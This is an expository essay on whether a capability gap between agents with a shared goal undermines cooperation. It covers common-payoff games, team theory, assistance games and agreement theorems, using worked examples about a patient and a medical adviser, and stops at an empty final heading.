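# Whether a Large Capability Gap Undermines Cooperation Between Agents With Shared Goals

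## What a shared goal and a capability gap are

A patient and a medical adviser are a simple example of two agents with a shared goal and a capability gap. Both want only the patient's recovery, but the adviser knows far more medicine. They could still come into conflict. They may interpret the same symptoms differently, or agree on the illness but want different treatments. The adviser may begin a treatment without asking, or withhold a fact that would frighten the patient. The patient can't observe the adviser's motives directly, so he may doubt that she wants only his recovery. He may also believe that the decision is his, regardless of who knows more.

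### A shared goal as a common payoff

Two agents have a shared goal when they rank all outcomes, and all gambles over those outcomes, the same way, so that every outcome gives them the same payoff. A patient and an adviser may both prefer full recovery to partial recovery, and partial recovery to death. They still do not have a shared goal in this sense if the patient would risk death for a chance of full recovery and the adviser would settle for a sure partial recovery.

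The standard model of a shared goal is the common-payoff game from game theory. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines it as a game in which every combination of actions *a* gives all players the same payoff, so u_i(a) = u_j(a) for any players *i* and *j*. Its example is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. Each driver gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. The drivers can crash even though they have no conflicting interests.

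Few pairs of people meet this definition exactly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives the example of teammates who both want to win the match, but would each also like to score the winning point. Real doctors also have to consider their schedules and insurers. Designers of AI systems can come closer, because they can give several systems the same objective.

Two other things are easily mistaken for a shared goal. One is wanting the same thing, each for oneself. Two travellers who both want the last seat on a train seem to agree, but each one's best outcome is the other's worst. Francis I of France and Charles V both wanted Milan, and Francis supposedly promised to want whatever his brother Charles wanted. Philosophers mark the difference with two of Derek Parfit's terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Reasons for Action* explains. A moral theory is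 agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Each traveller's aim, "that I get the seat", is agent-relative.

People who build machines can also confuse copying a person's desire with sharing the person's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns from the person's behaviour that coffee is desirable. If the robot adopts this desire as its own, it and the person both want the same coffee for themselves. To share the person's goal, the robot would have to want the person to have the coffee.

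Wanting what someone would want if better informed can also be mistaken for sharing their goal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, while his helper knows the diamond is in box B. In this case, the informed wish and the shared goal coincide. Giving Fred box B serves his own goal, since he wanted box A only because he thought the diamond was inside.

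If learning or reflection would change what Fred ultimately wants, then wanting what he would come to want is different from sharing his current goal. Yudkowsky proposes to work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and he grades the results by distance. Fred would readily agree to a short-distance wish once someone explained it, but a long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to him. A helper who acts on a long-distance wish ranks outcomes as an imagined later Fred would, not as the present Fred does, so the two have different goals however kind the helper is. Likewise, the adviser stops sharing the patient's goal when she decides that he would prefer a shorter and more comfortable life if he understood what two years of treatment feel like.

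### Information, reasoning and power to act

A capability gap can be a difference in information, reasoning ability, or power to act. A doctor has more information than her patient if she has seen a scan that he has not. She reasons better if both of them can see the scan but only she can work out what a shadow on it means. She has more power to act if she can operate and he cannot.

Yudkowsky gives separate examples of lacking information and lacking reasoning. Fred is wrong about the boxes because he lacks a fact. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a far simpler way after another week's thought, has the facts already and needs only more time to think.

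The distinction matters because talking closes these gaps to very different degrees. One sentence from the adviser can remove a gap in information, if the patient believes her. It cannot remove a gap in reasoning, because the patient would need long study to check the argument behind her conclusion. Talking does not transfer power at all, although the person who has it can agree to use it as the other asks. Formal games represent information by what each player observes and power by the actions available to each player. They often do not represent reasoning ability, because the usual solutions assume that both players calculate perfectly. To include a gap in reasoning, a modeller has to add something, such as a chance that the weaker player picks the worse option.

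The gaps can also run in different directions. The adviser may know more about the disease, while the patient knows how badly he reacted to the last drug and how often he forgets his pills.

### Priors, private information and deference

Suppose the patient's illness has a common form and a rare form, and that the choice lies between a drug and an operation. The chances of recovery are these:

| Form of the illness | Probability | Recovery with the drug | Recovery with the operation |
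|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Rare | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The 70% and 30% are a prior, the probabilities an agent starts from before it sees any evidence. If the patient and adviser both start from these probabilities, they have a common prior. On the prior alone, the drug looks better because it gives a recovery chance of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, compared with 60% for the operation.

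The adviser now looks at a scan that shows for certain which form it is. The result is her private information, meaning she has seen it and he has not. If they use the drug for the common form and the operation for the rare one, the chance of recovery, calculated before anyone sees the scan, is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%. Nothing they could do together would give a higher chance. A best joint plan is a pair of strategies with the highest expected common payoff.

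Deference means leaving the decision to the other agent. If the patient defers to the adviser, they get 81%. If the adviser defers to the patient without telling him the result, he chooses the drug based on the prior alone, and they get 69%. If she tells him the result and he believes her, it doesn't matter who decides. This is an instance of a general theorem that information cannot hurt under ideal conditions.

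Under the strict test in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025), an agent has no private information if the other agent's observations always determine its own. By this test, an adviser who shows the patient the scan has no private information about it, even if the patient can't interpret it. Any advantage she still has in reading the scan is an advantage in reasoning.

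### Three grades of conflict

The mildest form of conflict is a joint result worse than the best joint plan would achieve. Nobody needs to be angry or even aware of it. The patient and the silent adviser who end up at 69% are one example. Another is two drivers who both keep left, which is worth 1 to each of them, when both keeping right would be worth 2 because the road is smoother there. A driver who moved over alone would cause a crash, so both stay on the left.

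A common-payoff game always has a joint strategy that is best for every player at once, as Chu and Halpern (2001) note in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, but agents can still miss it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites tests in which Anthropic gave groups of AI agents a shared task but gave some of the necessary facts to only one member. The groups failed to use those facts, and their accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model. This range is evidence that agents don't pool their information just because they share a task, but that the failure is far from inevitable.

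An override is a more open grade of conflict, in which one agent acts against the other's decision or without waiting for it. Suppose the scan shows the rare form, the patient has chosen the drug, and the adviser operates anyway. The chance of recovery rises from 20% to 60%, so an override can increase the payoff that both agents receive. The grades measure how openly the agents conflict, not how much they lose. Whether the adviser had any right to operate is a separate question in the debate over paternalism, which is interference with someone's choice, against their will, for their own good.

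At the most severe grade, each agent works to stop the other. The patient leaves the hospital and hides, and the adviser goes to court to have him brought back. Such obstruction can benefit a player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but in a common-payoff game any loss that one player inflicts falls on both. An agent that understands this has reason to obstruct only if it expects the other's action to lower the common payoff, or if it doubts that the payoff is common.

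Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more narrowly, only for agents whose goals differ, and call any shortfall between agents with the same goal "miscoordination". By their definition, a patient and an adviser who operates on him against his will are not in conflict if both want only his recovery. The wider sense of "conflict", which includes this case, is closer to ordinary speech. But Hammond and colleagues also use the distinction to describe the effects of greater capability. They think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, whereas greater capability may make the outcome worse between agents with different goals. This expectation concerns a general rise in ability, so it does not settle what happens when one agent improves and its partner does not.

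### Assistance games

The question matters for AI because much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, aims at a system that shares our goals. Following Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists possible targets for alignment, including a person's instructions, intentions, informed preferences and values.

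The main formal model is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is a common-payoff game, meaning that the person and the AI assistant receive the same reward. A quantity θ, drawn at random at the start, determines what the person wants. The person sees θ, but the assistant initially knows only the prior distribution it was drawn from. In every round, both see the state of the world, both act, and each observes the other's action. The assistant's objective is always to earn as much reward for the person as possible, while its estimate of θ improves. Economists study a related problem, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer must use incentives to steer an employee who has his own desires. An assistance game assumes the assistant has no such desires, so any remaining difficulty comes from what the assistant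 does not know.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A robot that hadn't seen the person's choice would treat θ as ½ and make 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

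If the person makes whatever is worth most at that moment, they make two staples whenever θ is below ½. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and ½, acts on the average of ¼, and makes 90 staples, with an expected value of 67.5. Seeing that one small choice raises the expected value of the robot's work by about a third.

The person can do slightly better by considering what the robot will infer from their choice. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00. But two staples lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In total, two staples and then 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each and then 50 of each are worth 51. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45, so in the best joint plan the person makes one of each whenever θ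 lies between 41/92 and 51/92. This plan averages about 69.3 over all values of θ, compared with 69.0 when the person considers only the immediate reward. The difference of 0.3 is a conflict of the mildest grade, and it arises even though the person and the robot have the same goal.

The robot in this example can make up to 100 items and the person only two, but the robot lacks information that the person has. In the medical case, the adviser has the information from the scan as well as the ability to operate. Emmons and colleagues cover such cases by letting each side observe things the other does not, about both the world and the person's wishes.

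A best joint plan also presumes that the two agents agreed on it beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program both a person and a robot to follow a set policy, and they left the problem of reaching one to later work. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study that problem in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Their person and assistant play many rounds, start without a common language and have to learn from each other's actions. They measure success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earn and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight. In the long run, their learning methods get the pair to at least 1 − 1/e of that benchmark, about 63%. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe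 are different turn out to be the same. This limit comes from the hardest games, and in the office-supplies game even the short-sighted person and the robot come within half a per cent of the best joint plan.

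## Why a capability gap does no harm under ideal conditions

Suppose the adviser learns to read scans better while the patient learns nothing. This widens the capability gap between them, but under ideal conditions it cannot lower the patient's chance of recovery, because the two can always go on as they did before. The argument comes from team theory, a branch of economics about groups whose members share a goal but have different information.

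### Team theory

The economist Jacob Marschak introduced team theory in 1955, and he and Roy Radner developed it in a 1972 book. *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) describes a team whose members start out not knowing certain facts but agree on how probable each possibility is. The team first chooses a rule for each member, which fixes what that member will do after each thing they might learn. It chooses all the rules together, and the best joint plan is the set of rules with the highest expected payoff. Each member then learns some of the facts and makes the decision their rule prescribes.

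Arrow analyzes managers who each control one ingredient of a joint product. Suppose one manager has flour and another has sugar. A cake takes one unit of each and sells for 1, while a unit of either ingredient sells for 0.25 by itself. Each manager has between 0 and 100 units, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows how much the other has. Arrow proves that the best rule in such cases is for each manager to send everything up to a common ceiling to the bakery and sell the rest.

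With these numbers the ceiling is 50. Raising it by one unit would produce an extra cake only if both managers had more than 50 units, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected gain is 0.25. Each manager would also give up a sale worth 0.25 half the time, for a combined expected loss of 0.25. The plan earns 35.4 on average, compared with 33.3 if they sent everything to the bakery and 25 if they sold everything separately. If the managers could see each other's stocks, they would send equal amounts and earn 41.7, so a telephone line would be worth buying for anything less than the difference of about 6.3.

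### Why more information cannot lower the best payoff

If one member of a team gets an extra piece of information and nothing else changes, that member can ignore it, so the team can still carry out every joint plan that it could before. The best plan with the information is therefore worth at least as much as the best plan without it.

The medical example shows why the freedom to ignore information matters. Without a scan, the best plan is to give the drug, which offers a 69% chance of recovery. If the adviser has a scan that is right 80% of the time, whichever form the patient has, she can give the drug when the scan indicates the common form and operate when it indicates the rare one. This raises the chance of recovery to 74.4%.

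With a scan that is right only 60% of the time, the same rule gives 67.8%, which is worse than having no scan. The best plan is to ignore such a scan and keep the 69%, because even when it indicates the rare form, the patient still has a 61% chance of having the common one, and the drug is slightly more likely to work than the operation. The scan has to be right more than 7/11 of the time, or about 64%, before it should change what the adviser does.

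The same reasoning applies to a gap in power, because the adviser is free not to perform a new operation she learns. It also applies to communication. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which models when an assistant lets a person switch it off, proves that a larger set of possible messages cannot lower the best payoff, since the two agents can leave the new messages unused. It also proves that if one agent knows everything the other knows, there is a best joint plan in which the better-informed agent decides alone. If one agent can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision with no loss of payoff.

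Two ways of informing a team are harder to compare when neither simply adds information to the other. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, proved an exact condition for ranking them. As Garber and colleagues restate it, the first is at least as good as the second for every common payoff if and only if adding noise to the first can produce the second. The noise must be added to each player's observation separately. A shared coin toss may determine how much noise each player gets, but the noise in one player's observation must not depend on what the other player saw.

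An example from Garber and colleagues illustrates the condition. It amounts to a game with two fair coins. A project is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match, and dropping it is worth 0. A person sees one coin and an assistant sees the other. They cannot talk, but the assistant can carry out the project, drop it or leave the decision to the person. The best they can do is an average of ¾. Now suppose the person learns only whether the coins differ, and the assistant learns nothing. Neither knows how either coin landed, but they average 1 because they can carry out the project exactly when the coins differ. The change destroyed some information, but it also gave the person some of the assistant's information. Adding noise to each observation separately can't transfer information between them.

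Lehrer and colleagues dealt with games in which the players act once, at the same time. Emmons and colleagues extended the result to games played over time, where one agent's actions can change what the other observes.

### Games in which information hurts everyone

When interests differ, information can make every player worse off. In one example, two players guess the colour of a card, the second after hearing the first's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither has seen the card, the second player does best by naming the opposite colour, and each expects $3. If someone shows them both the card, both name its true colour and get $2.

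If the players pooled their winnings, the loss would disappear. They would still name different colours, with one player giving a wrong answer on purpose, and would collect $6 between them every time.

Each player in this game is worse off because the other also knows the card. A second player who secretly looked at it would get $4 on average. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, made a more general argument of this kind, objecting that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. When he placed both situations inside one larger game, a player who alone received better information could not be worse off in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

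Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) proved in *Positive value of information in games* that more information benefits all players if a single combination of payoffs is best for all of them. Common-payoff games always meet this condition. They also proved a partial converse. If the possible payoffs force a trade-off between players, there are games with those payoffs in which some player does better with less information. The first result guarantees that the better-informed players have a good equilibrium available, but not that they will reach it.

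### Telling the truth when payoffs are common

If the patient makes the decision, he needs the adviser to report the scan truthfully. Suppose the scan is now perfect and he acts on whatever she reports. If she reports the rare form when he has the common one, he has the operation and his chance of recovery falls from 90% to 60%. If she reports the common form when he has the rare one, it falls from 60% to 20%. She wants his recovery as much as he does, so neither lie can help her. In general, a listener in a best joint plan responds to each true report with the action that has the highest expected shared payoff, so a false report can only lead to an action that is best for some other situation. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore describe team members as having an "automatic incentive" to cooperate.

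A small difference in payoffs can destroy this. Suppose the adviser earns a fee for operating that is worth as much to her as 40 percentage points of the patient's chance of recovery. When he has the common form, the truth is worth 90 to her and the lie is worth 60 + 40 = 100, so she would always report the rare form. A patient who knows about the fee ignores her and takes the drug, which brings his chance of recovery back to 69%. Both would do better if she could make honest reports believable, because his chance would rise to 81% and her payoff to 93, counting the fees.

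*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies the same difficulty in firms, where a manager may gain by sending head office false information that brings more resources to his own unit. One remedy it considers is to pay each manager a fixed amount plus a share of the whole firm's profit. The managers then rank outcomes as the firm does and behave as a team. But a manager who performs badly reduces all the others' pay, and the scheme does not single him out.

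Economists have also asked which agreements can survive among people who know different things. Their main tool is the core, the set of agreements that no group can improve on for all its members by breaking away. *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy* (Wilson, 1978) extends the core to people with different information and shows that communication can do harm by ruining insurance. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy one of their harvests, each worth 100, but not whose. If each farmer values a harvest at the square root of its worth, sharing the surviving one gives each about 7.1, while going without insurance gives an average of 5. If they learn beforehand whose field will flood, the lucky farmer refuses to share. In one of Wilson's examples, communication disrupts insurance so badly that the core is empty, meaning that for every agreement, some group could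 do better by breaking away. Farmers who cared only about their total harvest would have no use for this insurance, so learning about the flood could not hurt them.

Agreements can also break down when everyone votes against them. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six definitions of efficiency. These differ in when one measures people's welfare, such as before or after they receive private information, and in whether one allows for their incentives to lie. The paper gives an example of a rule that is efficient given those incentives but that everyone may vote to replace. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can withstand such a vote.

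When agents have a common payoff, all six definitions select the same rules. If a rule chooses the action with the highest common payoff for every combination of facts the agents hold between them, no other rule does better for anyone at any stage. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, so nobody has a reason to vote against it.

Bargaining becomes simpler for a similar reason. The 1984 solution described in Myerson (2005) measures each person's interests by a "virtual utility" that adjusts for the temptation to pose as someone else. For example, the seller of a sound car has to distinguish himself from sellers of bad cars, so his virtual utility exaggerates how much his preferences differ from theirs. Agents with a common payoff gain nothing by posing as someone else, so they don't need this correction. They also have no surplus to divide, because they all receive the same payoff from any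 given outcome.

### What the ideal conditions are

The patient and adviser can count on the full 81% only if several conditions hold. They need a common prior, because an adviser who thinks the patient has the wrong probabilities may expect him to choose badly even after an honest report. Agreement theorems state when two people with a common prior must arrive at the same probabilities. It must also be common knowledge that they share the goal, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. A patient who wrongly suspects a fee will ignore an honest adviser. Finally, they need unlimited communication and faultless reasoning, and must follow the same plan.

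Faultless reasoning includes drawing the right conclusions from what the other agent does. In the model of Garber and colleagues, an assistant may reveal something about what it has seen by leaving a decision to a person. If the person overlooks this, giving the person more information can lower the payoff, although giving the assistant more still cannot.

### Two good plans that fail when mixed

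Even if all the other conditions hold, two agents can fail by following different plans. Suppose the adviser can send the patient only one word about the perfect scan, "positive" or "negative". "Positive" could mean that the scan detected the rare form, or it could mean good news, the common form. Either code works perfectly if both of them use it:

| Chance of recovery | Patient takes "positive" to mean rare | Patient takes "positive" to mean common |
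|---|---|---|
| Adviser uses "positive" for rare | 81% | 48% |
| Adviser uses "positive" for common | 48% | 81% |

If they use different codes, the patient has the operation when he has the common form and takes the drug when he has the rare one. His chance of recovery is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%, well below the 69% he would have had without any scan. The theorem that information cannot hurt still holds, because it concerns the best joint plan, which these two are not following. A patient who thinks both codes equally likely would do better to ignore the message, since acting on it gives him only a 64.5% chance on average. He should act on it only if he is more than 64% sure of the code. The threshold is the same as for an unreliable scan because doubt about the code makes the message unreliable in the same way.

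Nothing about the illness favours one code over the other, so the adviser can't find the right one by learning more medicine. Knowing more about patients would help her. If nine in ten patients take "positive" to mean the rare form, she can use that code and achieve 77.7% on average. With a short conversation beforehand, she would achieve the full 81%.

### How hard the best plan is to find

Before two agents can agree on a good plan, at least one of them has to find it. The one-word game has only 16 joint plans, because the adviser has four ways to assign words to the two forms of the illness and the patient has four ways to respond. But the number grows quickly. In the assistance games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, a person with ten possible preferences and ten possible actions and an assistant with ten possible actions have 10²⁰ joint plans.

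Some team problems have simple solutions. As *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts, Radner found that if all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and costs are quadratic, at least one optimal plan uses only linear rules. But Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, even when each member decides only once. A fast method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

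The problem becomes harder still when the agents act repeatedly and each sees only part of what happens. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan is then NEXP-hard, and Emmons and colleagues point out that the result covers assistance games with incomplete observations. NEXP is a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long even to check. It is proven that no fast method exists for the hardest of these problems, whereas for NP-hard problems this remains a conjecture. So no fast method can find the best joint plan in every such game, however capable the agents are.

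Ananthakrishnan and colleagues separate this computational difficulty from the difficulty of coordinating. Their 63% limit on what a fast method can guarantee applies even if a single planner chooses both agents' strategies, so it doesn't come from the lack of a common language. In their method for coordinating, the person works out a good joint plan, follows their own half and rarely changes it. The assistant learns from experience which responses earn the most, and adapts quickly when the person changes strategy.

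The pair can learn faster if they agree in advance on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to strategies for the assistant. They then need about four times as many rounds to halve their average shortfall from the 63% benchmark, compared with about sixteen times as many without the code. These figures follow from the growth rates in the proven guarantees, so a particular pair may learn faster.

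The 63% limit also applies to two equally capable agents, so a capability gap doesn't cause it. The method works even when the two differ in reasoning ability, because only the person has to plan for both.

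## How beliefs can differ when goals do not

Two agents who share a goal will prefer the same action if they agree on how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If their probabilities differ, they may prefer opposite actions even though they want the same result. People who have seen different evidence often disagree at first, so the question is whether they would still disagree after an honest conversation.

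### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have a common prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

For example, suppose an illness has four equally likely variants, W, X, Y and Z, and a drug cures only W and Z. The patient has W. The adviser runs a test that separates W and X from Y and Z, so she learns that he has W or X and puts the chance that the drug will work at 1/2. The patient knows only that he has no rash, which rules out Z, so he puts the chance at 1/3.

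Each can already work out the other's estimate. The adviser knows that neither W nor X causes a rash, and the patient knows that the adviser's test leaves one curable and one incurable variant whatever the result. They still disagree. Aumann used an example with this structure to show that knowing each other's estimates is not enough for agreement. The estimates aren't common knowledge yet, because the patient can't rule out Y, and if he had Y, the adviser would be unsure whether he had a rash.

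When they talk, the patient says 1/3, which makes it public that he has no rash. The adviser then says 1/2. If her test had pointed to Y or Z, she would now know that he had Y and would have said 0. The patient can therefore rule out Y, and he moves to 1/2 as well. He already knew her number, but he learns from her not changing it after hearing his.

The proof of the theorem starts from the fact that once the estimates are common knowledge, it is also common knowledge that the truth lies in a certain set of possibilities, here W and X. The adviser's estimate must be the same everywhere in this set, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given only that the truth lies in the set is an average of her estimates across it, so it equals her estimate. It also equals the patient's estimate for the same reason, since they have the same prior and the set is the same. The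 two estimates must therefore be equal.

The theorem holds even when people do not exchange exact numbers. Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that if it is common knowledge that one person's estimate is at least as high as the other's, the estimates must already be equal.

When two people come to agree, one may change their estimate much more than the other. Suppose the patient and adviser start out thinking that every possible success rate for a drug is equally likely. The adviser has seen it work for 7 patients out of 8, so she estimates 80%. The patient knows one person who took it without success, so he estimates 33%. If each knows how many cases the other has seen, they can work out the results from each other's estimates. Both then conclude that the drug worked 7 times out of 9 and estimate 73%. The patient has moved by 39 points and the adviser by 7. If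 they don't know how many cases the other has seen, they may need several exchanges to reach agreement, because her 80% could also come from 3 successes out of 3.

### When one agent knows everything the other knows

If the adviser knows everything the patient knows and more, and they share a prior, the patient should adopt her estimate in full. Suppose again that the illness has a common form and a rare one, with a prior of 30% for the rare form. A scan that is right 70% of the time indicates the rare form, and only the adviser sees it. Her estimate for the rare form is then 50%. The patient has the rare form in half of the cases in which she would report 50%. He knows only that he is in one of those cases, so his estimate should be 50% too.

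If he split the difference and settled on 40%, modest and fair as that may seem, he would choose the drug. With the chances of recovery given earlier, the operation is better only when the rare form is more than 43% likely. The drug would give him a 55% chance of recovery, compared with 60% for the operation.

A similar rule applies when each agent knows something the other doesn't. Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, imagines Alice and Bob discussing whether anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%. Alice hears this and replies that it is 90%. If they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to average 90%, rather than the 10% or 15% one might expect him to move to out of respect for her. His estimate might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict whether it will be higher or lower than hers.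 If she could, she would already have a reason to change her own estimate.

*Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) states the general result that agents with common priors cannot publicly predict the direction in which another agent will disagree with them. Real people routinely can. In an example from Cowen and Hanson, John thinks a passing car was six years old and Mary then says three. Mary can usually predict that John's next guess will be above three. Cowen and Hanson add that people don't typically give way even to those who are demonstrably more able.

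Small doubts about a report don't justify ignoring it. Suppose the patient's estimate is 30% and he hears the adviser say 90%, but he thinks there's a 10% chance that he misheard her and learned nothing. His new estimate should be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. He should stay near 30% only if he thinks it very likely that something went wrong.

### How long agreement takes

People can't tell each other everything they know, but Aaronson proved that this is much less of an obstacle to agreement than it seems. He had at first suspected that it was why honest, rational people disagree. Two agents with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, by exchanging about 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is on the order of a thousand messages of only two bits each.

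The bound doesn't depend on how much either agent knows, so a wider information gap does not raise it. It holds because the agents' estimates improve as they talk. As long as there is more than a δ chance that their estimates still differ by more than ε, each message lowers the average squared error by at least δε². On a scale from 0 to 1, this error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so it can fall by that amount at most 1/(δε²) times.

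A gap in reasoning is harder to deal with. An agent that describes the world with 10,000 yes-or-no facts would need a prior over 2^10,000 possible states. Aaronson therefore also considers agents that estimate by sampling and add a little noise to their messages. The number of calculations they need doesn't depend on how much they know either, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 0.1, this quantity is a billion, and Aaronson concedes that the method is impractical.

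### The same evidence and different priors

Two agents with different priors can reason perfectly, see the same evidence and still prefer opposite actions. Suppose the patient initially thinks he has a 1% chance of having the rare form, while the adviser puts it at 50%. They both see a test result that is 20 times as likely if he has the rare form as if he has the common one. This likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies the odds each started with, so the patient's go from 1:99 to 20:99 and the adviser's from 1:1 to 20:1.

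| | Patient | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rare form, before the test | 1% | 50% |
| Rare form, after the test | 17% | 95% |
| Recovery with the drug | 78% | 23% |
| Recovery with the operation | 60% | 60% |
| Preferred treatment | Drug | Operation |

The patient thinks his chance of recovery is 18 percentage points higher with the drug than with the operation, while the adviser thinks it is 37 points higher with the operation. Exchanging estimates does not help them if they know each other's priors. When she says 95%, he can infer that she combined her prior with a test result he has already taken into account. Their disagreement is then common knowledge, and each can predict what the other will say next.

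New evidence can lead the patient and the adviser to agree on a choice even when exchanging opinions does not. A second, independent test result of the same strength would bring the patient's probability to 80% and the adviser's to 99.8%, and both would then choose the operation. If they have to decide before they can run another test, they need a way to settle who chooses.

The distance between the priors also matters. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against the idea that "anything can happen" once economists drop the assumption of a common prior. One way to measure the distance is to add up the absolute differences between the two priors' probabilities for each possibility. The total is 0 for a common prior and at most 2. For the patient and adviser, it is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

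### Reaching agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies groups of people and AI systems that start from different priors. In Nayebi's method, the agents exchange estimates until their remaining beliefs are compatible with some common prior, then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's method. For two agents and one question, this takes on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world that the task distinguishes.

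If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the situation, D is about a million, and each additional fact doubles it. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi said that D is usually exponentially large in practice.

It is less clear that every method must take this long. Nayebi's lower limit on communication for all possible methods grows with the number of agents and questions, but not with D. Nayebi proves that communication must grow with D only for methods in which each bit of a message changes the relevant likelihoods by no more than a fixed factor and the agents construct a common prior in a particular way. For these methods, part of the required communication is proportional to D times the distance between the priors.

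Nayebi's guarantee also assumes that disagreement is informative. In the proof, as long as the agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message that narrows down what it considers possible. The patient at 17% and the adviser at 95% cannot surprise each other, because they have seen the same test and know each other's priors. Exchanging more messages would not change either estimate unless one of them gave up a prior.

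When the agents' reasoning is limited, the time that Nayebi's method needs grows exponentially with D. In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents with a common prior only have to come within 0.5 of each other half the time, while being fairly hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. Even then, the formula gives a number of calculations with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. But Nayebi also proves that for any method of a certain type, based on sampling from the agents' priors, some pairs of agents would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with D. Their priors differ so little that almost no sample reveals the difference, as can happen when they disagree about a very rare danger. Nayebi concludes that people should try to agree with AI systems on a small set of objectives and concentrate on the situations where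 safety is most at stake.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result by replacing perfect rationality with a condition that agents can check against experience. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model take turns giving estimates about one case a day until their estimates are close, and the outcome is revealed later. The model has data from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

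The condition is a form of calibration. On the days when the doctor estimated 40% and the model then predicted 70%, the event must happen 70% of the time. Its frequency must also match the model's prediction for every other pair of estimates, in every round of conversation. The doctor must meet the same condition when responding to the model. If both meet it, then over enough days their estimates come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Their final estimates are also more accurate than either one's first estimates. An efficient algorithm can convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it is paired with.

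The doctor and the model can also name the treatment they think best instead of giving probabilities. They then need at most 1/(εδ) rounds before each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own, however many outcomes are possible.

Calibration deals with differing priors by testing them against outcomes. If 95% of patients with a certain test result turn out to have the rare form, a doctor who keeps saying 17% is not calibrated, and the guarantee doesn't apply until the doctor improves. This requires many similar cases with outcomes that both sides can see, so it doesn't help with an operation that nobody has tried before or one whose effects take decades to appear. Collina and colleagues have a version for single decisions, but it again requires the agents to have a common and correct prior.

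The table compares the results for ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors in the first two rows:

| Result | What the agents need | Length of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | A common prior and perfect reasoning | 1,000 messages |
| Nayebi | Perfect reasoning and disagreements that are still informative | D + 10,000 messages |
| Collina and colleagues, agreeing on estimates | Calibration over many cases with known outcomes | At most 1,000 rounds on 90% of days |
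| Collina and colleagues, agreeing on actions | Calibration over many cases with known outcomes | At most 100 rounds on 90% of days |

### Agreeing without using what both know

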